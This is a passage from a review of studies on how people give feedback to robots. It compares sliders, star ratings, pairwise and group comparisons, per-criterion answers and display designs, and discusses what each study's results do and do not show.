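The studies with people used the drink-serving arm and a set of 120 recorded trajectories. Because of the pandemic, participants worked remotely, watching pairs of videos side by side in a browser. Before starting, they passed a two-question quiz on the interface and filled in a form with their preferences on five factors: the drink, the pan's orientation, the route over or behind the pan, the height of the path and the speed. Wilde and colleagues included the form to encourage consistent answers. It probably made the participants more consistent than ordinary annotators, who often work out what they want as they go along.

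In the first study, 18 people answered ten questions in each of three conditions: a three-way choice with random pairs, a slider with random pairs, and a slider with pairs chosen by information gain. In the second, 14 people used both formats, with all pairs chosen by information gain. All sliders had a step of 0.1. After each set of ten questions, participants watched the trajectory that the learned model scored highest and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered ten slider questions about random pairs, which the researchers held back to test the learned models.

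The test measured how much probability each model assigned to the participant's actual answers. The result is a log-likelihood, and values closer to zero are better.

| Study | Choice of pairs | Format | Log-likelihood of ten held-out answers | Rating of the final trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Three-way | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 | Random | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | Information gain | Slider | −29.7 | 4.2 |
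| 2 | Information gain | Three-way | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Information gain | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 |

Slider training gave better predictions of held-out answers than training on the three-way choice in both studies (p < .001). If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, slider training made each held-out answer 4.5 times as probable on average in the first study and 5.6 times in the second.

The ratings of the final trajectories, however, did not consistently favour either format. People liked the result of the three-way choice slightly more with random pairs and the slider's result slightly more with information gain, but neither difference was statistically significant. The standard errors were 0.2 to 0.3 points and the groups were small, so the studies could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

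Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy. Most average ratings were around 4 or higher, so ten questions in either format may have been enough to find a trajectory that people liked. The robot can do this by identifying only the top of the ranking, but to predict answers about random pairs, it must also estimate which of two mediocre trajectories someone would prefer, and by how much. This explanation fits the simulations, where relative reward was also close to its maximum with both formats.

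People found the three-way choice easier than the slider, rating it 4.5 out of 5 against 3.8 in the first study and 4.6 against 3.6 in the second (p < .01). More surprisingly, they did not find the slider more expressive, although it was meant to let them express more. The three-way choice scored 4.1 for expressiveness and the slider 3.8 in the first study, a difference that was not significant, and both scored 4.3 in the second. Wilde and colleagues think a better interface might help, as might questions designed to use the slider's finer positions.

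They conclude that the gain in learning outweighs a small loss in ease of use. That seems right for modelling a person's tastes, for instance to predict how they would react to new situations. But for a user who just wants a drink brought in the right way, the slider made ten questions harder to answer without producing a noticeably better result.

### Did the test favour the slider?

All ten held-out questions used a slider, so the models trained on slider answers were tested in the same format. If people have habits that appear only when they use a slider, those models could learn the habits as well as the preferences. Wilde and Alonso-Mora make the general point that measures of prediction are indirect and depend on the set of test questions.

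Wilde and colleagues anticipated the objection and reanalysed the first study. They trained each model on the first seven answers in its condition and tested it on six others, half of them slider answers and half three-way choices. Both slider conditions still beat the three-way choice (p < .05), so it is less likely that the whole advantage came from the format of the test. But half of the test answers still came from a slider, and the paper doesn't report results for the two formats separately. A test with only three-way choices would have been more convincing, because it would have shown whether the slider's advantage carried over to a different format.

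The log-likelihoods also call for some caution. The slider had 21 positions, so a model that gave each position the same probability would score 10 × ln(1/21) = −30.4. Again assuming natural logarithms, the best slider-trained models did only slightly better than this, at −29.7 and −28.8. The slider-trained models with random pairs did worse, and the models trained on three-way choices did much worse. To score below −30.4, a model must have given very low probabilities to some of the positions that people chose. The large gap between the formats may therefore partly reflect confident mistakes by the models trained on three-way choices, rather than the slider-trained models having learned people's tastes in detail.

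The rule for "about equal" could produce such mistakes. A model trained on three-way choices has no slider positions to learn from, so it has to estimate a user's saturation point from how often they answer "about equal". The rule assumes users give that answer whenever their preference is less than halfway to the saturation point. If they keep it for near ties, they will give it less often than the rule predicts. The model will then estimate the saturation point too low and predict that they will drag the slider to the ends of the bar. Every moderate slider answer in the test would count heavily against the model, even if it had learned the user's preferences quite well.

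This conjecture would explain why the formats differed more in the studies with people than in the simulations. The simulated users always followed the rule for "about equal", whereas the participants could use the button as they liked. In simulated driving with a noise of 0.3, the two formats had almost the same log-likelihood, and a simulation of the drink-serving task followed the same pattern. Wilde and colleagues explain that bad predictions are penalised only slightly when the noise is high, because the model already assumes that answers will be scattered along the bar. But in the studies with people they set the noise even higher, at 0.35, and the formats were still 15 to 17 points apart.

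The noise level of 0.35 is based on rather little data. In a pilot study, three men aged 27 to 40 each answered 20 slider questions and 10 three-way questions. The researchers tried noise levels from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that best predicted ten of the slider answers. A value fitted this way reflects both imprecise slider answers and any errors in the model, such as a feature missing from the list or a preference that isn't a simple weighted sum. Wilde and colleagues take the high value as a sign that their model of the user may be inaccurate. They suggest learning the noise level from each person or no longer assuming that the noise follows a bell curve.

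The simulations also used the same noise level for both formats, so they can't show how much noisier answers become when people are asked for a degree. To find out, researchers would have to repeat questions in both formats. In the studies with people, training on slider answers greatly improved predictions of other slider answers, so the answers carried usable information despite their noise. It is unclear how much of that information concerns the robot's behaviour and how much concerns the way each person uses a slider.

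### Numbers in newtons and words like "a bit"

Wilde and colleagues chose a slider partly because it spares people from typing in a number. A study of a care robot suggests that people can find giving exact numbers unwelcome. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a control system for a robot arm that touches several parts of a person's body at once, for example while giving a bed bath. People differ in how much pressure they accept and where, so the robot needs their feedback.

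Madan and colleagues compared two ways of giving feedback on a robot's force. Participants could describe what they felt, as in "I feel slightly uncomfortable around my abdomen", or they could state how much the force should change, in newtons. The 11 participants were aged 21 to 28 and had no mobility limitations. They tried both methods while sitting in a wheelchair with the robot's forearm against their right arm, and again while lying on a bed with the robot's forearm touching their lower abdomen. The study used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person behind the scenes stands in for part of the system.

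Ten of the 11 participants preferred to describe what they felt. They also rated descriptions as less mentally demanding (p < .001), less irritating (p < .001) and less hurried (p < .05). These results are not surprising, since few people know how a newton of force feels on their stomach.

The result is limited evidence about degrees of preference in general, because the descriptions also contained a degree. The system converts each remark into a body part and one of four requests: a large decrease in force, a small decrease, a small increase or a large increase. "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes a small decrease on the abdomen. So participants were choosing between a coarse degree in everyday words and a precise one in an unfamiliar unit, and the coarse one was clearly less work. This gives some support for a graded comparison with a few worded steps, though participants were correcting one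 behaviour rather than comparing two. The experiment measured only workload, so each answer in newtons might still have taught the robot more. Madan and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between ease and precision.

### A fine scale used only for evaluation

Researchers can also use a slider to judge finished robot behaviour without training anything on the answers. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations*, Shi, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this with HOCALT, a system that converts videos of human hands into movements for a robot gripper. They wanted to know whether these movements looked as good as those a person produced by steering the robot with a virtual-reality headset and controllers.

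Ten participants compared the two kinds of movement on 11 tasks, such as pouring, cutting and cleaning a board. For each task, Shi and colleagues took 15 successful clips from each method and paired them at random in three rounds, which makes 495 pairs. The clips appeared side by side in random order, and participants didn't know which method had produced each one. They answered on a scale from −100 to 100, with 0 for no preference.

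HOCALT won 69.7% of the comparisons, or 80.4% if ties are left out. Its normalised preference score was 59.6. The paper doesn't explain the normalisation, but if 50 means no preference and 100 means the strongest possible preference for HOCALT, the average answer was only about 19% of the way from 50 to 100. On that reading, people often preferred HOCALT's movements, but not very strongly. A forced choice could not have shown how strong their preferences were.

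The study doesn't show whether those 19 points mean anything precise. Participants had to combine into a single number how reasonable, stable, safe and repeatable the behaviour looked and how suitable it would be as training data. Two people could agree on all of these and still put the slider in different places. Shi and colleagues tried no other answer format and trained no reward model on the answers, so the study shows that a 201-point scale is practical for robot videos, but not that it works better than a three-way choice.

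### No direct repeat so far

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between a slider and a three-way choice on a robot. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper, made a fairly similar comparison. It reported higher total rewards in simulated robot locomotion when people could state how strong a preference was than when they gave a single fixed preference. But the method also included a second model that predicted people's preferences to reduce the number of questions, so the main result doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format.

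Erdem Bıyık, one of the slider's inventors, has since worked on a different way to get more out of each answer. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, including Bıyık, 2025) describes a method that shows the user one trajectory at a time and asks for a remark such as "move farther from the stove". A remark gives the reason for a preference directly, whereas a slider answer gives only its strength, so the robot has to work out the reason from many answers. In studies with people, the method scored 23.9% higher than preference comparisons on participants' subjective ratings and was 11.3% more time-efficient.

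Hirota and colleagues' method differs from a comparison in several ways at once, and they did not test a slider. Users watch one video instead of two, and the robot needs advance training on pairs of trajectories with descriptions of how they differ. Users' remarks also usually don't say how much to change. "Move farther from the stove" could mean a few centimetres or the other side of the kitchen, and the robot has to try again to find out which.

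## Robot experiments: scores for single runs against comparisons

An absolute score needs only one run, while a comparison needs two. On a physical robot, runs take time and wear out the hardware, so scores would be the better choice if people gave them as reliably as they compare. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interactive Robot Task Learning* with 30 people who taught a humanoid robot a children's game. Some gave each attempt up to five stars, and others chose the better of two attempts. The robot learned faster from choices, and a follow-up without human judges suggests that the learning software was not the reason.

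### Teaching a robot to catch a ball in a cup

The robot, Pepper, is 1.2 metres tall and has a tablet on its chest. It held a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string, and had to swing its arm so that the ball landed in the cup. An experimenter had guided the arm through a first movement that missed, and every lesson started from that movement. The robot learned by adjusting fifty numbers that described how the arm's five joints moved. People's answers changed the movement directly, without a reward model.

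In the star condition, the robot made ten attempts, each a random variation on its current movement. The participant gave each attempt one to five stars. The software then averaged the variations, giving more weight to those with more stars, and used the result as the new movement.

In the comparison condition, the software generated one random change, added it to the current movement for one attempt and subtracted it for the other. The participant picked the better attempt, which became the new movement. In both conditions, the variations shrank at the same rate per attempt. A lesson ended after five hits in a row or after 80 attempts.

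Robots taught with comparisons first landed the ball in the cup on attempt 18.9 on average, against attempt 36 for robots taught with stars (p < .01). On average, they hit on 30% of attempts with comparisons and 18% with stars (p < .05). Three comparison lessons and eight star lessons ended without five hits in a row, although all but one robot in each condition learned the skill to some extent. Individual lessons varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 21 attempts for the first hit in both conditions, and each condition had only about 15 people.

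Despite this difference, the two groups gave similar questionnaire answers about the robot's success, their enjoyment, the interface and the workload. Star raters scored the robot's success slightly higher, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.7, but not significantly so. Each person had tried only one format, and most had seen the robot succeed in the end, so they had little reason to suspect that another format would have worked better. The lessons also took about as long in both groups, at 7.2 minutes with comparisons and 6.5 with stars.

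### Star raters became stricter

Hindemith and colleagues interviewed the participants afterwards, and many star raters said that their standards had changed during the lesson. At first they gave high ratings when the ball came close to the rim, but once the robot had succeeded, they gave them only for hits. One rater described the rule as "five stars for touching the cup, later only for hits".

The paper reports in its text that ten people changed strategy, but its table of interview results lists six who did and nine who didn't. The reported chi-squared statistic of 15.5 fits ten better, since ten would give about 14 and six about 7. Either count contrasts clearly with the comparison group, where none of the 14 people counted had changed strategy. Most of them picked the attempt in which the ball came closer to the cup, a rule that works equally well at the start and end of a lesson.

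A rater whose standards change between attempts can mislead the software. Suppose that in ten attempts the ball touches the rim on attempt 3, lands in the cup on attempt 5 and touches the rim again on attempt 8. A rater who becomes stricter after attempt 5 might give these 5, 5 and 3 stars. The software then gives attempt 3 as much weight as attempt 5, and more weight than attempt 8, although attempts 3 and 8 were equally good.

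But drift probably explains only part of the difference between the formats. Each update used only the latest ten ratings, so a rater who became stricter between two sets did no harm. Most of the drift also came after the first hit, so it can't explain why that hit took 17 more attempts with stars.

Early in a lesson, a more likely problem is that a five-star scale barely separates one miss from another. If all ten attempts get two stars, they get equal weight, and the random variations largely cancel out. One person who rated with stars reported rating strictly in the hope that the robot would change its movement, and was disappointed when it didn't. Uniformly low ratings would have had this effect, because they don't show the software which way to change the movement. Two others gave extra stars to motivate the robot. These raters treated the stars as praise or criticism, but the software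 used them only to weigh the ten attempts against each other.

Ten people in the comparison group said they had made mistakes, about as many as the nine star raters who said so. Several said the two attempts looked too similar or the difference was hard to judge. An "about equal" button would have suited them, but the software required them to pick a winner. Wrong choices of this kind do fairly little harm, because the slightly worse of two similar attempts is almost as good to follow.

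### The same lessons with a camera as judge

The two groups had used different learning algorithms as well as different answer formats, so the comparison algorithm might simply have been better. To check, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with two webcams. When the falling ball passed the height of the rim, the software measured how far it was from the centre of the cup. The star algorithm received these distances in place of ratings. For the comparison algorithm, the attempt with the shorter distance counted as the winner. Each algorithm completed 30 lessons.

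| Judge | Measure | Comparison algorithm | Star algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Attempt with the first hit | 18.9 | 36.0 |
| People | Hits as a share of all attempts | .30 | .18 |
| Camera | Attempt with the first hit | 27.9 | 24.1 |
| Camera | Hits as a share of all attempts | .19 | .25 |

With the camera as judge, the star algorithm had a higher share of hits than the comparison algorithm (p < .05), and the first hits came at about the same time (p = .94). The comparison algorithm therefore had no built-in advantage, and Hindemith and colleagues attribute its success in the first study to the people who used it. Judging from the table, people seem to have been better judges than the camera when they compared runs and worse when they gave stars. Hindemith and colleagues don't test these differences between the two studies, and some could be due to chance.

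The camera study leaves open at least three other explanations, one of which is the precision of the scores. The camera gave the star algorithm an exact distance for every attempt, whereas people had only five levels to choose from. In the comparison condition, the camera and the people both supplied a winner, so the information had the same form. Part of the star raters' disadvantage may therefore come from the coarse scale, and a 100-point scale might have reduced it. Rounding the camera's distances to five levels would have shown how much the coarseness matters.

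The two methods also differed in when the robot updated its movement. When participants compared attempts, the movement changed after every pair, with the chosen attempt as the new starting point. When they gave stars, it changed only after ten attempts, which they didn't know. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that the comparison method matched people's expectations better. The follow-up can't show whether faster, more intuitive updates helped people judge well, because it used a camera, whose judgements don't depend on when the robot responds. To separate the effect of the answer format from that of the timing, researchers could ask for stars on both attempts in a pair and update the movement after each pair.

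Comparing may also have made people look more carefully. Participants who compared attempts watched each one 1.14 times on average, while those who gave star ratings watched each one 1.02 times (p < .05). The number of replays did not correlate significantly with how well the robot learned, but a study of this size would detect only a strong correlation.

Cup-and-ball also favours comparisons, while many household tasks may not. Anyone can see which ball came closer to the cup, so the task is more like judging the sizes of circles, where direct comparisons had a large advantage over scores, than like judging a matter of taste. The experiment gives good reason to prefer its comparison method to its star method when beginners teach a robot a skill with a visible goal. It didn't test degrees of preference, because participants could only name the better attempt.

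### Ratings on a scale of one's own

People who rate robots also differ in the scale they choose. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate short clips of two simulated robots and let them decide how many levels to use. One robot was an arm that had to reach a red target and stay there, and the other was a one-legged robot that had to hop forward without falling. Participants could replay or skip clips, and could add a lower level if they saw something worse than anything before it.

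The rating scales had between 4 and 12 levels, and some people used certain levels only once. Participants also often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns (the total reward that the simulator's formula assigns to a run). Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people notice things the formula leaves out. That is plausible because the instructions described slow, controlled movements as better than fast, unstable ones. But a careless rater, or one whose standards drifted, would produce the same pattern. Only repeated ratings of the same clip could distinguish these explanations, and they report none.

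The training method uses only the order of a person's ratings, so it doesn't matter whether someone's best clips get a 3 or an 11. In each training step, the software picks one clip from every level the person used and ranks these clips by the total reward the reward model predicts. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and it falls to zero when the model puts the clips in the person's order.

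An older method gives each level a fixed range of rewards and pulls every clip's reward towards the middle of that range. When Kharyal and colleagues trained both methods on the same human ratings, the hopping robot reached an average return of 1,410 with the new method and 724 with the older one (p < .01). This large difference came from how the software used the ratings, so a robot that learns poorly from scores does not prove that the scores were poor.

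Kharyal and colleagues show that the model tends towards the average rating each clip would receive, so it can learn the right order despite random mistakes, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Drift in people's standards can break that condition when the robot improves during the lesson. If people become stricter as the robot gets better, a decent run near the end may get fewer stars than a clumsy run at the start. A reward model trained on all the ratings together would then learn that the clumsy run was better. If the clips were shown in random order, good and bad runs would be equally likely to be judged strictly, and drift would act more like random mistakes.

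For robots that learn while people rate them, Kharyal and colleagues propose letting the rating levels change. The software starts with several levels for poor behaviour, merges them into one as the robot improves, and adds new levels at the top. They compare this to response shift, the medical term for patients changing their internal standards for quality of life over time. They tested the method only with simulated ratings, so we don't know how well the levels would follow a real person's changing standards.

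The ratings from people still trained the robot arm almost as well as simulated ratings did, and participants reported an average workload of only 2.05 out of 7. The researchers added the workload survey partway through, so three of the eight participants did not complete it. The study also had no comparison condition. Kharyal and colleagues cite White and colleagues (2024), who found that people considered rating less demanding than comparing and felt more successful at it. In the cup-and-ball study, people reported about the same workload in both formats. So the evidence that comparisons are easier for people who teach robots is weaker than their popularity suggests.

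### Scores and comparisons from simulated judges

Simulations can test how much a robot could learn from each format if people answered well. In one set of experiments, Kharyal and colleagues gave their rating method and three comparison methods the same number of simulated answers based on the true reward. The rating method matched or beat the others on all six robot tasks, with a significantly higher final return on four. Each comparison covered two clips, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to give the comparisons as to give the ratings.

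In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly robot movement and driving. They calculated the return of each clip, divided the range of returns into ten equal steps and rated each clip from 1 to 10 according to its step. For comparisons, they marked the clip with the higher return as preferred and left out pairs with nearly equal returns. The other kinds included demonstrations, corrections and descriptions. A description assigns a value to a type of situation instead of a whole clip.

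When the answers contained no errors, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and descriptions generally did best. Metz and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the assumption that comparisons are superior. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, by contrast, simulated scores did worse than comparisons on robot movement. Those scores varied widely in size, so the fixed ten-step scale used by Metz and colleagues may partly explain the difference.

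Metz and colleagues then added noise to the ratings by moving each one up or down by a random amount from a bell curve, while keeping it on the scale. At a noise setting of 0.1, the standard deviation was one point out of ten. For comparisons, they added noise to the underlying rewards and chose the clip with the higher noisy reward, so most mistakes affected pairs with similar rewards. As the noise increased, the reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons matched the true reward less well, and the noise affected them more than it affected the models trained on descriptions.

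These results are compatible with the cup-and-ball experiment, because Metz and colleagues deliberately used comparable noise for every kind of feedback, while people may be much noisier when they score than when they compare. The simulated raters also never became stricter or tried to encourage the robot. Metz and colleagues call their noise model simple and recommend fitting it to measurements from people.

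The simulations give another reason to be cautious about judging formats by their reward models alone. Some models that matched the true reward closely produced mediocre behaviour, while others that matched it poorly trained a simulated humanoid to perform almost as well as an expert. In the slider experiments with the drink-serving robot, too, a more accurate model of the user did not necessarily lead to better behaviour.

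### Two answers about the same pair

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected a score and a preference from the same person about the same runs, whereas the studies described so far gave different people different formats or used no people. RoboArena is a shared testing scheme for robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies on the same type of robot arm, in scenes and on tasks they chose themselves.

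For each test, the evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which they were. The evaluator then gave three answers:

- a progress score from 0 to 100 for each run, based on the furthest point the robot reached in the task;
- a choice of the better run, on whatever grounds the evaluator thought right;
- a written reason for the choice.

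In 11% of the tests, or about 67 of 612, the scores didn't match the preference. The evaluator either preferred one of two runs with equal scores or preferred the run with the lower score. Atreya and colleagues don't give separate figures for these two cases, though only the second is a real contradiction.

The evaluators' written reasons show why they could clearly prefer one of two runs with equal scores. In one test, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it on the way and had to pick it up again. In another, both robots took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the one that put it on the table beside the bowl because that seemed more natural. In a third, both closed a drawer most of the way, but one stopped halfway through to deal with some plastic food. In a fourth, neither robot put a cloth on a screwdriver, but one at least put the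 cloth near a banana in the scene.

The progress score measured how far the robot got, while the preference could also reflect how smoothly, quickly or sensibly it got there, so the evaluators weren't being careless when the two disagreed. If two runs both deserve 100, the score can't show these other differences. A separate score for the quality of the movement might have recorded many of them. The disagreements therefore show what is lost by scoring only task progress, not that scores in general miss what comparisons capture.

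The 11% could also understate how often scores and preferences would conflict if people gave them independently, because the same evaluator had just watched both runs and could adjust one score in light of the other. Someone who sees only one run, as in the star condition of the cup-and-ball study, can't do this.

The disagreements had little effect on the overall ranking of the policies. Atreya and colleagues built a reference ranking by having evaluators score all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total. The average scores from the original pairs and the preferences both gave rankings close to this reference, and the closest came from analysing the preferences with a model that allows for differences between tasks.

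The preference-based ranking came closer to the reference than the score-based ranking did. This is a strong result for preferences because the reference favoured scores. It consisted of average progress scores, and two-sevenths of those scores were also used for the score-based ranking. The method of combining preferences mattered too, as the standard Bradley-Terry model did less well than the model that accounted for differences between tasks. The standard model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions, but the evaluator's choice gives little information about which policy is more capable if a task is so easy that both succeed or so hard that both fail.

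Over hundreds of tests, a policy that completes more tasks also tends to win more comparisons, so either format can reveal a broad difference in ability. The format matters more when judging two runs of the same task. A reward model trained on progress scores would get no signal to prefer the robot that held on to the mouse. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both rankings and describe how to add the scores to their preference model.

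### Machine judges that score and compare

Since people can't watch every run, researchers also train vision-language models, which process video and text together, to judge robots. These models can score a single video or choose between two, and the scores often conflict with the choices. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used a large model to label robot videos in both ways as training data for a smaller one. The large model also judged written answers to questions about the videos. In 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label, the item with the lower score won the comparison.

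That rate is nearly twice the 11% among RoboArena's human evaluators, even though it excludes pairs with equal scores, which the 11% includes. The tasks and scales differed, so the two figures don't measure how much less consistent machines are than people.

Wang and colleagues remove the conflicts by trusting the comparisons and changing the scores as little as possible. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds it up to 3. The new scores, 1, 3, 3 and 5, no longer contradict the comparisons, but they don't show which of the two middle videos was better.

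On new examples, a small model trained with the edited scores gave scores that were consistent with its comparisons 71.9% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the same model trained on the original labels. Its overall accuracy rose only from 77.1 to 78.0 out of 100. The method also depends on correct comparisons, and Wang and colleagues warn that it will copy any bias in them into the scores.

The evidence given for trusting the comparisons is a test on 1,000 randomly chosen examples that people had judged. The rank correlation between the small model's outputs and the human ratings was .55 when the model compared two items and .42 when it scored one. RoboReward, an earlier robot reward model, showed the same pattern, with .49 for comparisons and .38 for scores. Because the test measured the models' outputs against human ratings, it doesn't show whether people judge robots more reliably by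 comparing than by scoring.

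## Robot experiments: how the display and the choice of pairs affect answers

A person who doesn't notice that the robot bumped into something will misjudge the run on any answer scale. Several research groups have therefore kept the answer simple, usually a choice between A and B, and changed how people saw the runs, which runs they compared or what they were asked to judge. Some of these changes had large effects, but most of the studies changed several things at once, and few measured the answers themselves rather than what a robot learned from them.

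### Pointing out what people miss

For *FARPLS* (2024), Lyu, Das and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a simulated robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. Some had trouble deciding what mattered, because they didn't know what the robot could do or how long its path usually was. One had missed a small collision between the can and the table, and another called the job "incredibly tedious".

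The labelling system that came out of these interviews, also called FARPLS, adds buttons to the usual two videos that jump to key moments, such as a collision or the highest point of the can's path, and small charts that show where a run is unusual compared with the rest. The system starts with pairs that differ clearly and leaves similar ones for later. It also repeats an earlier pair after roughly every ten new ones, then praises the annotator if the new answer matches the earlier one or suggests a break if it doesn't.

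In the main study, 42 people judged 105 pairs each, plus ten repeats. Half used FARPLS, and half saw only the two videos and a progress bar. People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time with the plain display and 89% of the time with FARPLS (p < .01). If we ignore ties and assume that people have settled preferences but sometimes slip, these figures correspond to slips on about 12% and 6% of answers. FARPLS users also took longer, averaging 1,877 seconds compared with 1,350 for the others, or about 16 seconds per pair compared with 12.

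People with the plain display don't seem to have known that they were less reliable. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, not significantly below the FARPLS group's 5.3. But when the researchers later went through a list of features with them, 7 of the 21 said they hadn't noticed differences in speed, and 8 had overlooked the angle between the gripper and the can. Some annotators will probably misjudge their own reliability, even when they sincerely report how sure they are.

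The study can't show which of FARPLS's three parts helped, because the two groups differed in all of them. The order of the pairs may also have raised the score without improving anyone's judgement. FARPLS deliberately put clearly different runs first, and each repeat was drawn at random from the pairs a person had already judged, so the earliest pairs had the most chances to be repeated. About 3.5 of the ten repeats should come from the first 15 pairs.

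Highlighting could make answers more consistent without making them better reflect what people want. Someone who always rejected the run with the unusual chart would be perfectly consistent, but would be judging by what the software picked out. Training a reward model on each group's answers might have shown whether the extra consistency was useful, but Lyu and colleagues had too few answers to do that.

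### The same questions in three views

The viewpoint may also matter. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues asked 31 people how a small wheeled robot should drive past someone standing still. Each participant answered the same 25 forced choices three times, once in a virtual-reality headset from the standing person's position, once in a video from that position, and once in a video from above. The order of the views was random, and participants could not replay a run.

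On average, a participant's answers in any two views agreed on 67% to 69% of the questions. The view may not have caused all of the disagreement, because nobody answered the same question twice in the same view. If people have a fixed preference but answer against it 20% of the time, two sets of answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) even if the view makes no difference. That error rate is higher than the 12% in the plain FARPLS group, but quite possible for people who see each run only once.

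When people's answers differed between views, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths in the flat videos and wider curves in virtual reality. Random slips wouldn't favour one kind of path, so some of the changes seem to have been systematic. De Heuvel and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance because they hadn't controlled how the two runs in a pair differed. Still, it is plausible that people want more room when a robot seems to be driving towards them than when they watch it from above.

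The researchers then trained a reward model and a navigation policy on the answers from each view. Over 1,000 random scenes, the robot at its closest was on average 1.33 metres from the person with the policy trained on virtual-reality answers, and 1.20 metres with the one trained on the view from above. The policy trained on first-person videos took longer routes, 5.4 metres instead of 4.9. The paper describes one policy per view, so chance in training could account for part of these differences.

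Participants felt more confident in virtual reality than with either kind of video, and most ranked it first for usefulness. It is unknown whether their answers were also more reliable, because they did not repeat comparisons in the same view. The researchers' advice to use one view throughout a project is still sensible, because mixing views could add disagreements unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

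### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lets people judge many clips with one answer. It arranges the robot's recent clips in a wheel, with similar ones close together. The annotator picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong and says which group is better. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the software turns that answer into eight pairs, using every clip at least once.

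Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning trained a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. They spent 21 minutes using the group interface and 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface than with pairs. Of the group preferences, 10.8% disagreed with the robot's programmed reward, compared with 12.8% of those from pairs. Robots trained on the group preferences earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on pairs.

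That is a large difference, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that it is statistically significant. The group interface produced the better robot for seven of the ten participants, and chance alone would produce seven or more about 17% of the time. The 86.7% also overstates the gain in information, because the eight pairs from one group comparison aren't eight separate judgements. If the annotator picks the wrong group, all eight may be wrong. Participants found the group interface harder to use, and one described ordinary pairs as "less cognitively demanding".

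The choice of clips may have mattered more than the number of preferences. Kompatscher and colleagues ran a simulation in which every method used the same number of preferences. Robots trained on groups of clips picked by software did worse than robots trained on ordinary pairs (p < .05). Groups picked by a simulated user, who spread the comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good, gave the best average result, but the lead over ordinary pairs wasn't significant (p = .08).

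The paper's example of a robot learning to walk shows why the spread is useful. If people only say that standing is better than lying on the floor, the robot will learn to stand still. Someone also has to say that crawling forward is better than lying still. A person who can see all the clips can look for such a comparison, while software that picks the pairs with the most uncertain reward predictions may never show it. But the simulated user had access to the true reward of every clip, so a real person would probably choose less well.

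### Asking about one criterion at a time

People find it hard to give an overall preference between two runs when each is better in some way. For example, a robot arm plating toast may pick it up with its gripper fingers in one run, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula properly but drop the toast in the other. A slider doesn't solve this, because people still have to give a single overall answer.

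Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, asked annotators for a separate answer on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene or the quality of the plating. For the toast task, annotators named the criteria themselves. They compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers under 41 labels, or about five per pair. The reward model takes a video and the name of a criterion, and scores the video on that criterion. The robot's policy then learns from all the scores without merging them, and an operator can request high scores on particular criteria.

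Annotators gave about 1.85 times as many answers per hour as with a single overall preference per pair, because they gave several answers for each viewing. At five answers per pair, each pair would take about 2.7 times as long as with a single preference.

Across four tasks with a real robot arm, the method averaged a 75% success rate, compared with 34% for a policy trained on overall preferences with a similar number of answers. On the toast task, the rates were 70% and 10%. One task favours separate criteria by design, because the robot had to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the operator requested, and a single overall score can't specify a bowl. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 39%.

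These figures describe the robots, not how often people would have repeated an answer or agreed with each other. The training method also mattered a great deal. In a simulated task with two objects to put away, the policy that received separate scores succeeded 84% of the time. When Torne and colleagues averaged the scores into one number and trained with a different method, success fell to 18%. With overall preferences and the original training method, success was 73% to 79%. More detailed answers therefore helped only when the training method could use the detail.

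### Better pairs, or a hint about what to look at

Software can also make a question easier by choosing the two runs more carefully. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the software starts from several guesses about what the user wants and works out the best route for each. It then shows the user the two routes whose comparison should give the most information about their preferences. It can also alter the scene, for instance by changing a path from grass to gravel, if that makes the difference between the routes clearer.

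In their study, 25 people used CRED and two other methods to teach a robot arm to carry coffee without passing over electronics, and a delivery robot to stay off asphalt. One alternative built on *Asking Easy Questions*, an earlier paper by Bıyık and colleagues, and showed random routes in random scenes. The other showed variations on the route that seemed best so far. Each task involved six questions. The table gives medians.

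| Measure | CRED | Random routes | Variations on the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of learned and programmed reward, coffee | .97 | .75 | .51 |
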